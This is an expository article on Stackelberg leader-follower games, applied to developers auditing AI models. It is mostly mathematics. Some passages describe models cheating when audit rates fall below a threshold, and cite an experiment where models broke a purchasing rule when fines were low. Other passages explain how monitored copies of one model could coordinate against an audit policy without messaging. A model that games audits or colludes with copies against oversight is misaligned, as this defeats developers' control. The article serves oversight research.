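# Stackelberg games with several followers, and collusion among monitored copies of one AI model

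## What does committing first promise against a single follower?

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other players, the followers, observe it and respond. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934 for markets in which one firm fixes its output and its competitors adjust theirs. Economists and computer scientists have since applied it to tax audits, arms inspections and airport patrols. In each case, the leader has too few inspectors to check everything and must choose what to check, and the people being inspected can work out their odds of being checked.

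Researchers in AI safety have begun to use Stackelberg games to study the oversight of AI systems. The leader is a developer who decides how often to audit a model's work, and the follower is the model, whose conduct may depend on how likely an audit is. In practice a developer runs many copies of one model, sometimes with one copy checking another, and so faces many followers that might act together. The single-follower case is a natural place to start because its theory is nearly complete and favours the leader. The power to commit does not harm a leader who faces one follower, though it can harm a leader who faces several.

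A game in strategic form consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. A player may pick one action (a pure strategy) or randomise over several with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). When anyone randomises, players compare strategies by expected payoff. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest.

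Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1974, is looser than Nash equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows, then privately tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light plays roughly the mediator's role for two drivers at a crossing. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which the players' actions are drawn independently.

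With commitment, the leader first announces a mixed strategy that it cannot change. The follower learns the probabilities, but not which action the leader will draw, and then chooses its own action. For example, if a developer commits to auditing 10% of outputs, the model may know the figure but not which outputs are in the sample.

### An inspector and one inspected party

A small inspection game shows what commitment can be worth. Its payoffs are as follows, the leader's first in each pair.

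| | Follower complies | Follower cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Leader does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| Leader inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |

The leader loses 1 when she inspects an honest follower. When the follower cheats, she loses 10 if she misses it and 6 if she catches it, since some of the damage happens anyway. The follower gains 1 from cheating undetected and loses 9 when caught.

Suppose both choose at once. No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the follower complies, the leader would rather save the cost of inspecting, but if she does not inspect, the follower would rather cheat. If it cheats, she would rather inspect, and if she inspects, it would rather comply. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed. The leader inspects with probability 1/10, so cheating earns the follower 9/10 × 1 − 1/10 × 9 = 0, the same as complying. The follower cheats with probability 1/5, so the leader's expected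 payoff in equilibrium is −2 whether she inspects or not.

Now suppose the leader commits to inspecting with probability 1/10, the same rate as in the simultaneous game. The follower is again indifferent, and if it complies, her only loss is from the occasional wasted inspection, so her expected payoff is −1/10. Only the follower's behavior has changed. In the simultaneous game, the leader would stop inspecting if the follower were certain to comply, so certain compliance cannot be part of an equilibrium. It becomes possible when she commits because she can no longer stop inspecting in response.

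When the leader inspects with probability exactly 1/10, the follower is indifferent between cheating and complying, but in equilibrium it complies. If it cheated, the leader would get 9/10 × (−10) + 1/10 × (−6) = −9.6. She can instead inspect with probability 11%. Cheating then earns the follower −0.1, so it strictly prefers to comply, and her payoff is −0.11. By inspecting with a probability closer to 1/10, she can bring her payoff as close to −1/10 as she likes. If the follower cheated even occasionally when indifferent, she would do better slightly above 1/10 than exactly at it, and from any point above 1/10 she could do better still by moving closer. No commitment would then be best, but an equilibrium of the game with commitment requires a best one.

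Game theorists settle such ties with either the optimistic rule, under which the follower picks whichever of its best responses is best for the leader, or the pessimistic rule, under which it picks the one that is worst for her. Both rules give the same value in this game, −1/10, but under the pessimistic rule the leader can only approach it, not reach it.

The leader can gain from committing first even when the equilibrium without commitment is pure. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) opens with a game in which the leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are (1, 1) for U and L, (3, 0) for U and R, (0, 0) for D and L, and (2, 1) for D and R. U is better for the leader than D whatever the follower does, so without commitment she plays U, the follower plays L, and she gets 1. If she commits to D, the follower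 switches to R and she gets 2. If she commits to playing U 49% of the time, the follower still plays R and she gets 2.49 on average. At 50% the follower is indifferent between L and R, and she gets 2.5 on average if the follower chooses R.

### Why commitment does not hurt

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that in any finite two-player game, the leader's equilibrium payoffs with commitment are, as a set, at least as high as her Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs without it.

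A leader who commits first against a single follower does at least as well as in her favourite Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in her favour. She can commit to her own strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to it. Another commitment may give her more.

Correlated equilibria need one more step, because the leader's and follower's actions may depend on each other. Each recommendation the mediator might give the follower implies a conditional distribution over the leader's actions. The recommended action is a best response to that distribution, since otherwise the follower would disobey. The leader's overall payoff is a weighted average of her payoffs across the recommendations, so she does no worse than the average under at least one of them. She commits to the conditional distribution for that recommendation.

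The inspection game illustrates this step. Its Nash equilibrium, read as a correlated one, has two cases. With probability 4/5 the follower hears "comply" and the leader expects −0.1. With probability 1/5 it hears "cheat" and she expects −9.6. Her average is −2. By committing, she gets the good case every time. Similarly, a leader facing one follower gains nothing from sending it private signals, because she can always settle on the single recommendation that serves her best.

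The words "as a set" matter when the follower is indifferent between two actions and the leader cannot break the tie. In most games a small change in the commitment breaks any tie, as the move from 10% to 11% did, and the leader then has a single equilibrium payoff that is at least as good as every Nash payoff. But suppose the inspected party can do honest work carefully or sloppily. Both ways are worth 0 to it in every circumstance, but sloppy work lowers the leader's payoff by an extra 3. No inspection rate gives the follower a reason to prefer careful work. Depending on which it picks, the leader's payoff with commitment lies anywhere from −3.1 to −0.1. Without commitment, it lies anywhere from −4.4 to −2. Commitment raises both ends of the range, as the theorem implies. But the theorem does not imply that the worst outcome with commitment beats the best outcome without it, and here it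 does not, since −3.1 is below −2. A leader who wants a guarantee, meaning the lowest payoff she can count on given a stated assumption about the follower, has to look at the lower end of the range.

### Computing the best commitment

The leader's best commitment against one follower can be computed in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The follower can always respond with a pure strategy, since mixing best responses earns it nothing extra. So the leader can go through the follower's actions one at a time and, for each, find her best commitment among those that make that action a best response.

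Each question is a linear program, a maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Write s₁ for an action of the leader, s₂ for the follower's action under consideration, u₁ and u₂ for the two players' payoffs, and p(s₁) for the probability the leader puts on s₁. She then solves:

- maximise Σ p(s₁) u₁(s₁, s₂), summing over her actions s₁,
- subject to Σ p(s₁) u₂(s₁, s₂′) ≤ Σ p(s₁) u₂(s₁, s₂) for every alternative s₂′ of the follower,
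- with all p(s₁) non-negative and summing to 1.

Some of these programs may have no solution, because no commitment makes the corresponding action optimal for the follower, but at least one program has a solution. The leader uses the commitment from the program with the highest value. This method assumes the optimistic rule, since the constraints allow ties and the program breaks them in her favor.

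In the inspection game, the leader solves two programs with one unknown, the inspection probability p. To induce compliance, she maximises −p subject to 1 − 10p ≤ 0, which gives p = 1/10 and a value of −0.1. To induce cheating, she maximises −10 + 4p subject to 1 − 10p ≥ 0, which also gives p = 1/10 but a value of −9.6. She chooses the first. The follower is indifferent between complying and cheating at p = 1/10, so the leader's payoff there differs by 9.5 depending on how the follower breaks the tie.

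Conitzer and Korzhyk merge the separate programs into one, whose variables are the probabilities of each pair of actions. The merged program is the standard one for correlated equilibria, but without the leader's obedience constraints and with her payoff as the objective. Deleting constraints cannot lower a maximum, so the theorem about correlated equilibria follows. On games with 50 actions per player, the merged program was usually much faster than the separate ones, though preliminary tests suggested that this advantage might not last in larger games.

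### A developer as leader and a model as follower

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game. In such a game, a defender spreads a limited number of resources over a set of targets. An attacker observes the probability that each target is covered, then strikes one. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if it is covered and one for each if it is not.

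The proposal applies this at three stages. During training, the targets are pieces of human feedback that a dishonest annotator might corrupt, and the defender decides which to recheck. Before release, the targets are domains such as coding or medicine, and an auditing organisation decides how to divide its reviewers among them, given that errors may be more common in coding but more serious in medicine. After release, the targets are tasks, and the defender assigns each to one of several models that differ in cost and reliability. Kim and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that much remains to be estimated, starting with the payoffs.

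Their attacker is a malicious annotator, a user with a hostile prompt, or nature, meaning the worst failure that could occur. They deliberately avoid attributing agency to the AI model, so treating the model itself as the follower is a further step that needs its own justification.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a game between a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to check them. Let Ω be what the solver gains from misbehaving, r_A its reward for a good answer or an unchecked one, and r_M its reward when an audit catches it misbehaving. The auditor gains r_catch for a catch, loses r_audit on every audit, and loses a further r_fp on a false alarm. In the mixed equilibrium, the auditor checks with probability Ω / (r_A − r_M), and the solver behaves well with probability (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch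 + r_fp).

This is the inspection game again. With Ω = 1, r_A − r_M = 10, r_catch = 5, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 0, the formulas give an audit rate of 1/10 and good behaviour 4/5 of the time. A harsher penalty r_M lowers the audit rate but doesn't change the solver's behaviour, because an auditor who is free to choose audits less when the penalty itself deters cheating. Commitment is one remedy. Agarwal and colleagues try another, an outer program that keeps adjusting both parties' rewards as they learn. On a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, they report up to 52% fewer hallucinations in programming tasks than their best baselines. That is encouraging, but hallucinating code is very different from cheating because the model has calculated its odds of being caught.

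What, then, does a developer assume when she relies on the result for one follower?

The leader assumes that the follower has fixed payoffs and that she knows them. A small error about those payoffs can cause a large loss. In the inspection game, the critical audit rate is g / (g + l), where g is the gain from cheating unseen and l is the loss when caught. With g = 1 and l = 9, the rate is 10%. If the true gain is 1.2, the rate is nearly 12%. A developer who audits 11% of outputs to leave a safety margin then gets a payoff of about −9.6, because the follower always cheats.

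The evidence that language models have goals of the required kind is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to the pairwise choices of seven models in each of four domains, such as animals and public policy. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889, so the stated preferences are orderly. However, the paper also reports a gap between preferences of this sort and the models' behaviour, and an audit policy has to change behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context. If the gain from cheating shifts in the same way, no single audit rate is right for every deployment, and the developer must either set the rate for the deployment where that gain is largest or accept some cheating.

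The leader also assumes that the follower knows her policy. Kim and colleagues concede that full observation is unrealistic, though an annotator may well learn which samples tend to get a second look. They call the assumption conservative because a policy that holds up against an attacker who knows it should hold up against one who knows less. This is right when the worry is that the policy will leak, and it is always right in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It is less convincing for deterrence. A follower in the inspection game that believes the audit rate is 5%, when it is really 11%, expects to gain 0.5 by cheating, so it cheats. To deter it, the leader needs it to see and believe the real rate. A model that starts each session without memory of past audits can learn the rate only from its training or from what it reads in the session.

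Finally, she assumes that the follower responds to incentives, which could mean either that it works out its best response or that training moves it there. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Such a follower moves towards its best response over many updates, at a rate proportional to a margin, which in their notation is the audit rate times (r_A − r_M), minus Ω. At an audit rate of 10% the margin is zero and training gives no push towards compliance, so the developer can't rely on the textbook assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. At 20% the margin is 1, and the developer's payoff once the model complies is −0.2, still far better than −2.

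The other meaning is that a model with fixed weights reads about the policy and weighs it up. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this on twelve models, most of them open-weight. Each played a purchasing assistant whose instructions included a rule to buy only from certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the rule was phrased as a command and the instructions mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time, although a pure cost-minimiser would have broken the rule. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, several models complied less often, and Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied at least 90% of the time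 in all these variations of the commanded rule.

Each figure rests on at most 25 trials, so only the large differences mean much. The fine also fell on the company rather than the model, so the experiment measures how a model weighs its user's money, and we may learn little from it about a model with aims of its own. Even so, the drop from 100% to 34% conflicts with the inspection game, in which adding a penalty can only make compliance more attractive. Some of these models seem to have treated the weak penalty as a price for breaking the rule, as Okamoto and colleagues argue by analogy with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. If so, a developer who announced an audit rate below the critical one could do worse than one who gave the order without mentioning an audit rate.

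## What changes when several followers respond?

Once the leader commits, a single follower can simply compare its own actions and pick the best. When there are two followers, the best action for each depends on what the other does, so they are playing a game with each other.

Suppose the inspector now watches two agents, checking each independently with the same probability. Each agent's choice gives the agent and the inspector the same payoffs as before, except that each agent gains 4 more if both cheat and she inspects neither. At an inspection rate of 11%, which deters a lone agent, an agent that cheats while the other complies has an expected payoff of −0.1. If both cheat, each has an expected payoff of −0.1 + 4 × 0.89², or about 3.07.

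An agent should therefore comply if it expects the other to comply, and cheat if it expects the other to cheat. Both complying and both cheating are Nash equilibria, and they give the leader −0.22 and −19.12 respectively. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent cheats about 3% of the time. All three are consistent with the announced rate of 11%, so the followers' best response to that rate is undefined without an assumption about how they play.

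### How the followers might play

*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) distinguishes between how the followers play and which equilibrium they reach if their game has several. The followers may move one at a time, simultaneously and cooperatively, or simultaneously and each for itself. The main combinations give the following results in the two-agent inspection game at 11%.

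| Assumption | What it asks of the followers | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium best for the leader | Each expects the other to comply | −0.22 |
| Nash equilibrium worst for the leader | Each expects the other to cheat | −19.12 |
| Correlated equilibrium | They see a shared or linked signal | Anywhere from −19.12 to −0.22 |
| Hierarchy of moves | The second sees what the first has done | −19.12 |
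| Merged follower | They choose both actions together | −19.12 |

A Nash equilibrium requires no communication, but each follower must correctly anticipate the other's strategy, and the definition does not explain how they do this. The optimistic assumption is demanding in this game. Each agent must forgo a gain of 3.07 because it expects the other to do the same. The pessimistic assumption does not imply that the followers are hostile, or even that they will reach the bad equilibrium. Coniglio and colleagues treat the optimistic and pessimistic values as bounds on the leader's payoff when she assumes nothing about which equilibrium the followers reach.

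Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti point out in *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (2017) that, as with one follower, an optimistic equilibrium always exists but a pessimistic one may not.

In a correlated equilibrium, the followers need a signal to act on but no binding agreement, since each does best by following its own part. For example, both agents might cheat when a coin they can both see lands heads and comply when it lands tails, which would give the leader about −9.7 on average. The followers' payoffs need not be identical. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial Team Games* (2025) proposes an equilibrium for players with different payoffs who cooperate against an adversary. Given the adversary's strategy, their joint play is a correlated equilibrium. The paper selects the equilibrium of this kind that is best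 for the cooperating players as a group.

In a hierarchy, agents move in order, and later agents see earlier moves. If the first agent cheats, the second does best to cheat too, since its payoff is then 3.07 instead of 0. The first agent can foresee this, so it cheats. Moving in sequence therefore removes the good equilibrium, even though the agents have not spoken to each other.

A merged follower is several followers treated as one player. This usually requires that they can communicate or agree on a plan beforehand, and that each then sticks to it, which can be hard when a follower would gain by deviating alone. Followers who all receive the same payoff, called a team, don't have this problem. The team's best joint action is a Nash equilibrium among its members, because if one member could gain by deviating, all of them would gain, and the action would not have been the best.

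### A game in which commitment hurts

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that commitment does not hurt the leader against one follower, but found that most of their conclusions no longer hold in games with three or more players. In one of their examples, a leader plays against a team of two followers and loses whatever each follower gains.

Suppose there are two sites, A and B, and the leader can guard only one. Each follower goes to one site. If they meet at the unguarded site, they each get 4. If they meet at the guarded site, they each get 1, and if they split up, they get nothing. The table shows each follower's payoff, and the leader's payoff is its negative.

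| | Both go to A | Both go to B | They split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader guards A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Leader guards B | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If all three move at once, the game has five Nash equilibria, which reduce to three cases when sites A and B are treated as interchangeable.

- The leader guards A and both followers go to A. A follower who left alone would get 0 instead of 1, and the leader would lose 4 instead of 1 by guarding B. Her payoff is −1.
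- The leader guards A and each follower independently goes to A with probability 4/5. A follower expects 4/5 × 1 from going to A and 1/5 × 4 from going to B, so it is indifferent. The leader's payoff is −4/5. Guarding B would give her −13/5.
- Everyone picks a site with probability 1/2. The followers meet half the time, and when they do they get 5/2 on average, so the leader's payoff is −5/4.

The simultaneous game has no other equilibria. If the leader randomises, she must be indifferent between the sites, so the followers must meet equally often at A and at B. This happens in equilibrium between the followers only when everyone chooses each site with equal probability. The leader's equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game therefore range from −5/4 to −4/5.

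She now publicly commits to guarding B with probability x and A with probability 1 − x. Each follower's expected payoff is 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x if both go to A, and x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 3x if both go to B. Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium between the followers for every x, because a follower who goes elsewhere alone gets nothing.

If the followers settle on the better of the two, the leader loses the larger of 1 + 3x and 4 − 3x. The first rises with x and the second falls, so her loss is smallest when they are equal. This happens at x = 1/2, where both are 5/2. She loses more with any other commitment. At x = 0.6, for example, the followers can meet at A and get 2.8 each. With her best commitment against a team that coordinates this way, she loses 5/2, twice her loss in the worst equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

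The trouble comes from a change in the followers' behaviour, as in the one-agent inspection game. The leader's strategy stays the same, since she also guards each site half the time in the worst simultaneous equilibrium.

### Why seeing the commitment helps a team

The followers cannot hold the leader to −5/2 when everyone moves at once. If both were sure to go to A, she would guard A, and they would get only 1. To get more, each has to randomise so that she cannot predict where they will go. They randomise separately, so half the time they go to different places.

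Once the inspector has committed, the two followers no longer need to randomise. She can't move her guard in response to a predictable choice, so both can go to A every time and be sure of meeting. Commitment therefore hurts her here, although it helped her against a single inspected party.

Von Stengel and Koller had already studied such teams, with the order of moves reversed, in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). In their model, the team members first choose their mixed strategies without any shared source of randomness, and a single adversary then replies. Team-maxmin strategies maximize the team's worst-case payoff. Their main result, as Schulman and Vazirani state it in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (2019), is that the adversary always has a reply that forms a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game with these strategies.

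The team-maxmin equilibrium is the team's best Nash equilibrium when the adversary's payoff is the negative of the team's. In any Nash equilibrium, the adversary's reply harms the team as much as possible, so the team gets the worst-case payoff of its strategies. No strategies have a higher worst-case payoff than the team-maxmin strategies. In the game of the two sites, the team-maxmin strategies are to choose evenly, and their value to the team is 5/4.

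*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that a team-maxmin equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate games, and recommends it for security problems in which one agent controls several resources that cannot communicate. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extends the existence result to games with infinitely many strategies, under conditions on the strategy sets and payoffs. These properties make the equilibrium an attractive prediction for simultaneous play. But a leader who used it to predict how a team will respond to her announced policy would expect a loss of 5/4, when the team can make it 5/2.

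How much the order of moves matters depends on whether the team can coordinate its randomisation. In his lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (2021), Farina distinguishes teams that cannot communicate at all, teams that can agree on tactics before play, and teams that can also talk privately during play. In a game with one move each, the last two come to the same thing. The team's payoffs in the game of the two sites are:

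| | Team commits first | Leader commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Members randomise independently | 5/4 | 5/2 |
| Members share a random plan | 5/2 | 5/2 |

A team with a shared plan can toss one coin to choose a site for both members, so it doesn't need to see the leader's policy. Only a team without a shared plan gains from moving second, because seeing the policy lets its members choose the same site without a shared coin toss.

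The benefit of moving second can grow quickly with the size of the team. Farina gives a simpler game in which two team members and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. The team gets 1/4 if its members must commit first and independently, but 1/2 if the opponent commits first. If the team has ten members and every penny must match, it gets only 1/1,024 when its members commit first, but still 1/2 when the opponent does.

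Schulman and Vazirani calculated the largest possible advantage of committing last in zero-sum games between two teams of k players, with payoffs between −1 and 1. If each player has two actions, the largest advantage is 2(1 − 2^(1−k)). This is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two, and close to 2, the full range of payoffs, for large teams.

Their proof also bounds the damage in the game of the two sites. For any joint plan of a team of k members with m actions each, they construct independent strategies under which every combination of actions has at least m^(1−k) times its original probability. Two followers with two actions each can therefore get at least half of what a coordinated team would get, even when acting independently, provided no outcome gives them a negative payoff. Since the team-maxmin equilibrium is the leader's worst Nash equilibrium, announcing her strategy can at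 most double her worst loss in such games, as it does in the game of the two sites.

At x = 1/2, a leader who wants a guarantee cannot count on losing less than 5/2. Both sites are worth 5/2, and the followers can break the tie with anything they both notice, even the alphabetical order of the sites. Farina points out that a team can agree on a random plan by reading a common clock, without exchanging messages during play. Still, −5/2 may be a poor forecast, because followers who cannot talk may guess. They would then miss each other half the time, and the leader would lose only 5/4 on average. If x is not exactly 1/2, there is no tie. At x = 0.6, for example, each follower can work out that A is the best joint choice.

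*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) describes real situations in which a team cannot coordinate because rules forbid communication or security makes it impractical. A developer might try to prevent coordination between two copies of a model by keeping them from exchanging messages. The game of the two sites suggests that this is not enough if both copies know the audit policy and want the same thing, since each can work out the same joint reply from the policy alone. It is less clear whether the developer should then keep the policy secret, because deterrence depends on the followers knowing it.

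### What survives of the single-follower theorem

Every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game is still possible when the leader moves first. If she commits to her part of one, the followers' parts remain an equilibrium among them, because none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. Her best possible equilibrium payoff is therefore at least as high as in the simultaneous game.

With several followers, however, the leader can no longer count on them to play their parts in an equilibrium. A single follower that is not indifferent has only one best response, so a leader who commits to her part of an equilibrium knows what she will get. Two followers may have several equilibria even when neither is indifferent in any obvious way, and adjusting her commitment slightly, such as from 10% to 11%, does not remove the bad ones. When both followers go to A, each would do strictly worse by leaving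 alone, at every value of x.

In the game of the two sites, the leader's equilibrium payoffs with commitment range from −5/2 to −4/5, and every value in between is possible. She gets −4/5 when she commits to guarding A and each follower goes there with probability 4/5. She gets −1 when she commits to guarding A and both followers go there. She has no reason to change this commitment if she expects the followers to respond to any other by meeting at the better site, which would leave her with at most −5/2. Commitment therefore lowers the bottom of her payoff range from −5/4 to −5/2 and leaves the top unchanged. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem rules out such a drop when there is only one follower.

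Commitment hurts the leader here because the two followers can coordinate with it but could not without it. If they had been a merged follower all along, the single-follower theorem would apply, and commitment would not hurt her. It would not help her here either, because her payoff would be −5/2 with or without it.

The loss that commitment made possible can also occur in a correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and sends both followers to A or both to B, while the leader independently chooses each site with probability 1/2. No player gains by deviating, and the leader gets −5/2. She can never do worse than this in equilibrium, because guarding each site half the time limits her loss to 5/2 whatever the followers do.

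The leader can do better with a mediator than by committing to a strategy. Suppose the mediator draws "leader guards A, both followers go to A" with probability 5/14 and the same outcome at B with probability 5/14. The remaining 4/14 is divided equally among the four cases in which the followers split up, with the leader at either site. A follower told to go to A expects 5/7 whether it obeys or goes to B, so it has no reason to disobey. The leader, told which site to guard, expects −5/7 if she obeys and −20/7 if she disobeys. This is an equilibrium, and no correlated equilibrium of the game gives her more than −5/7. The most she can get by committing to a mixed strategy is −4/5, even if the followers break every tie in her favour.

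This could not happen with one follower, because the leader could pick the recommendation that served her best and commit to her side of it. That fails with two followers, because the recommendations that serve her best split them up. She loses nothing when they split up, but followers who knew this was about to happen would not go along. They obey because neither knows what the mediator has told the other. A leader who commits publicly to one mixed strategy gives up that uncertainty, though she might restore some of it by sending the followers private signals.

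If the followers may play any correlated equilibrium of the game that remains after the leader commits, her pessimistic value is still at least as high as her worst correlated equilibrium payoff in the simultaneous game.

To see why, call her pessimistic value v. For every commitment she can make, the followers have a correlated equilibrium that gives her v or less. The set of such equilibria for each commitment is convex, meaning that any random mixture of two of them is also in the set. And if a sequence of her strategies and a sequence of equilibria from their sets both converge, the limiting equilibrium is in the limiting strategy's set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore gives a strategy for her and an equilibrium from that strategy's set to which the strategy is a best response. Together they form a correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so her worst correlated equilibrium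 in that game gives her at most v.

In the game of the two sites, the leader's worst correlated equilibrium payoff and her pessimistic value with commitment are both −5/2. The argument for correlated equilibria does not carry over to Nash equilibria, because a mixture of two Nash equilibria is usually not one. "Both go to A" and "both go to B" are each Nash equilibria between the followers, but the followers need a shared coin to randomize between them. The conclusion does not carry over either, since the leader's worst Nash payoff in the simultaneous game is −5/4, while her pessimistic value with commitment is −5/2. Whether commitment is safe against several followers therefore depends on what it is compared with. It cannot leave the leader worse off than the worst correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game, but it can leave her worse off than she was if she was relying on the followers'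 inability to coordinate.

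## How hard is it to compute the best commitment?

A leader who faces one follower can find her best commitment by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. If she faces two followers who reach a Nash equilibrium, no comparably fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the worst case, she cannot even quickly compute what a given commitment guarantees.

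The open question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can verify a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For example, the satisfiability problem is to decide whether a logical formula, such as "(x or y) and (not-x or z)", is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

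A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so we can prove that another problem is NP-hard by giving a reduction, which is a way to use a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem to solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

A leader who cannot find the best commitment might accept one that comes close. Poly-APX is the class of optimisation problems for which some polynomial-time algorithm always gets within a polynomial factor of the best value. This is a weak requirement, since for an input of length 100 the guaranteed value might be only a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of the best. If a problem is not in Poly-APX, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within any polynomial factor of the best.

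### Results by game and by behaviour

Basilico and colleagues proved the results for followers who reach a mixed Nash equilibrium, and Coniglio and colleagues proved the results for followers who use only pure strategies. Other researchers have looked for easier cases among games with more structure. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) studies polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others and adds up the payoffs. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which each player picks one resource, such as a road, and gets a payoff that depends on how many others pick it.

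In the table, the leader may randomise, and every negative result assumes that P does not equal NP. "Fixed" means that the algorithm's running time may grow quickly with the number of followers, but not with the number of actions.

| Game, and how the followers play | Followers | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any payoff table, best response | 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Any payoff table, mixed Nash equilibrium | 2 or more | Not in Poly-APX | Not in Poly-APX |
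| Any payoff table, pure Nash equilibrium | 2 | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any payoff table, pure Nash equilibrium | 3 or more | Polynomial | Not in Poly-APX |
| Any payoff table, hierarchy of moves | 2 or more | NP-hard | – |
| Polymatrix, mixed Nash equilibrium | 2 or more | Not in Poly-APX | Not in Poly-APX |
| Polymatrix, pure Nash equilibrium | Fixed, at least 3 | Polynomial | Not in Poly-APX |
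| Polymatrix, pure Nash equilibrium | Not fixed | Not in Poly-APX | Not in Poly-APX |
| Polymatrix, followers do not affect each other | Fixed | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Polymatrix, followers do not affect each other | Not fixed | Poly-APX-complete | Poly-APX-complete |
| Congestion, same resources for all, costs rise with use | Not fixed | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Congestion, same resources for all, other costs | Not fixed | Not in Poly-APX | Not in Poly-APX |
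| Congestion, different resources | Not fixed | Not in Poly-APX | Not in Poly-APX |

"Poly-APX-complete" means that an algorithm can guarantee a solution within a polynomial factor of the optimum but, in general, nothing much better. Castiglioni and colleagues credit the result for hierarchies to Conitzer and Sandholm and state it only for the optimistic rule. They note that the optimistic problem is again solvable in polynomial time if the followers can play correlated strategies.

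The first row holds only for games in which each player moves once. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) lists the one-follower problem as NP-hard for game trees that contain chance events or simultaneous moves. A developer whose model takes many steps, with audits along the way, may therefore face a hard problem even with only one copy.

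### A leader with nothing to choose

Basilico and colleagues proved the result for mixed equilibria using a game in which the leader has only one action. They built on a 2008 construction by Conitzer and Sandholm that turns a logical formula into a two-player game. A player can name a literal (a variable or its negation) or a clause (one of the bracketed parts of the formula). Each player also has an action that amounts to opting out.

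Setting x true, y false and z true satisfies the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or z)". If both players randomise evenly over the corresponding literals, x, not-y and z, each gets 2. A player who names a clause instead gets 3 if the other's literal is not in that clause and 0 if it is. Each clause contains exactly one of the three literals, so naming a clause also pays 2 on average, and neither player gains by switching. If z were false, the players would randomise over x, not-y and not-z. The second clause contains none of these, so naming it would always pay 3. An assignment that fails to satisfy the formula therefore does not produce an equilibrium.

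Every player opting out is always an equilibrium, and it gives each player a tiny payoff. If no assignment satisfies the formula, it is the only equilibrium.

Basilico and colleagues then add a leader and make the two players her followers. She has only one action, and it has no effect on them. Each follower has m actions. The leader gets 1/2^m from a follower that opts out and 1 from a follower that does anything else. Under the optimistic rule, she gets 2 in total if some assignment satisfies the formula and 2/2^m if none does, so an algorithm that computes her payoff also solves satisfiability.

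Even an approximate answer would reveal whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. The two possible values differ by a factor that doubles with each extra action per follower and exceeds a billion at 30 actions. An algorithm that always got within a smaller factor of the best value would return more than 2/2^m exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The game's description grows only polynomially with the number of actions, so the gap eventually exceeds any polynomial factor.

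For the pessimistic rule, the leader's payoffs are swapped, so she gets 1 from a follower that opts out and 1/2^m from one that does anything else. In the followers' equilibrium that is worst for her, she then gets 2 if no assignment satisfies the formula and 2/2^m if one does.

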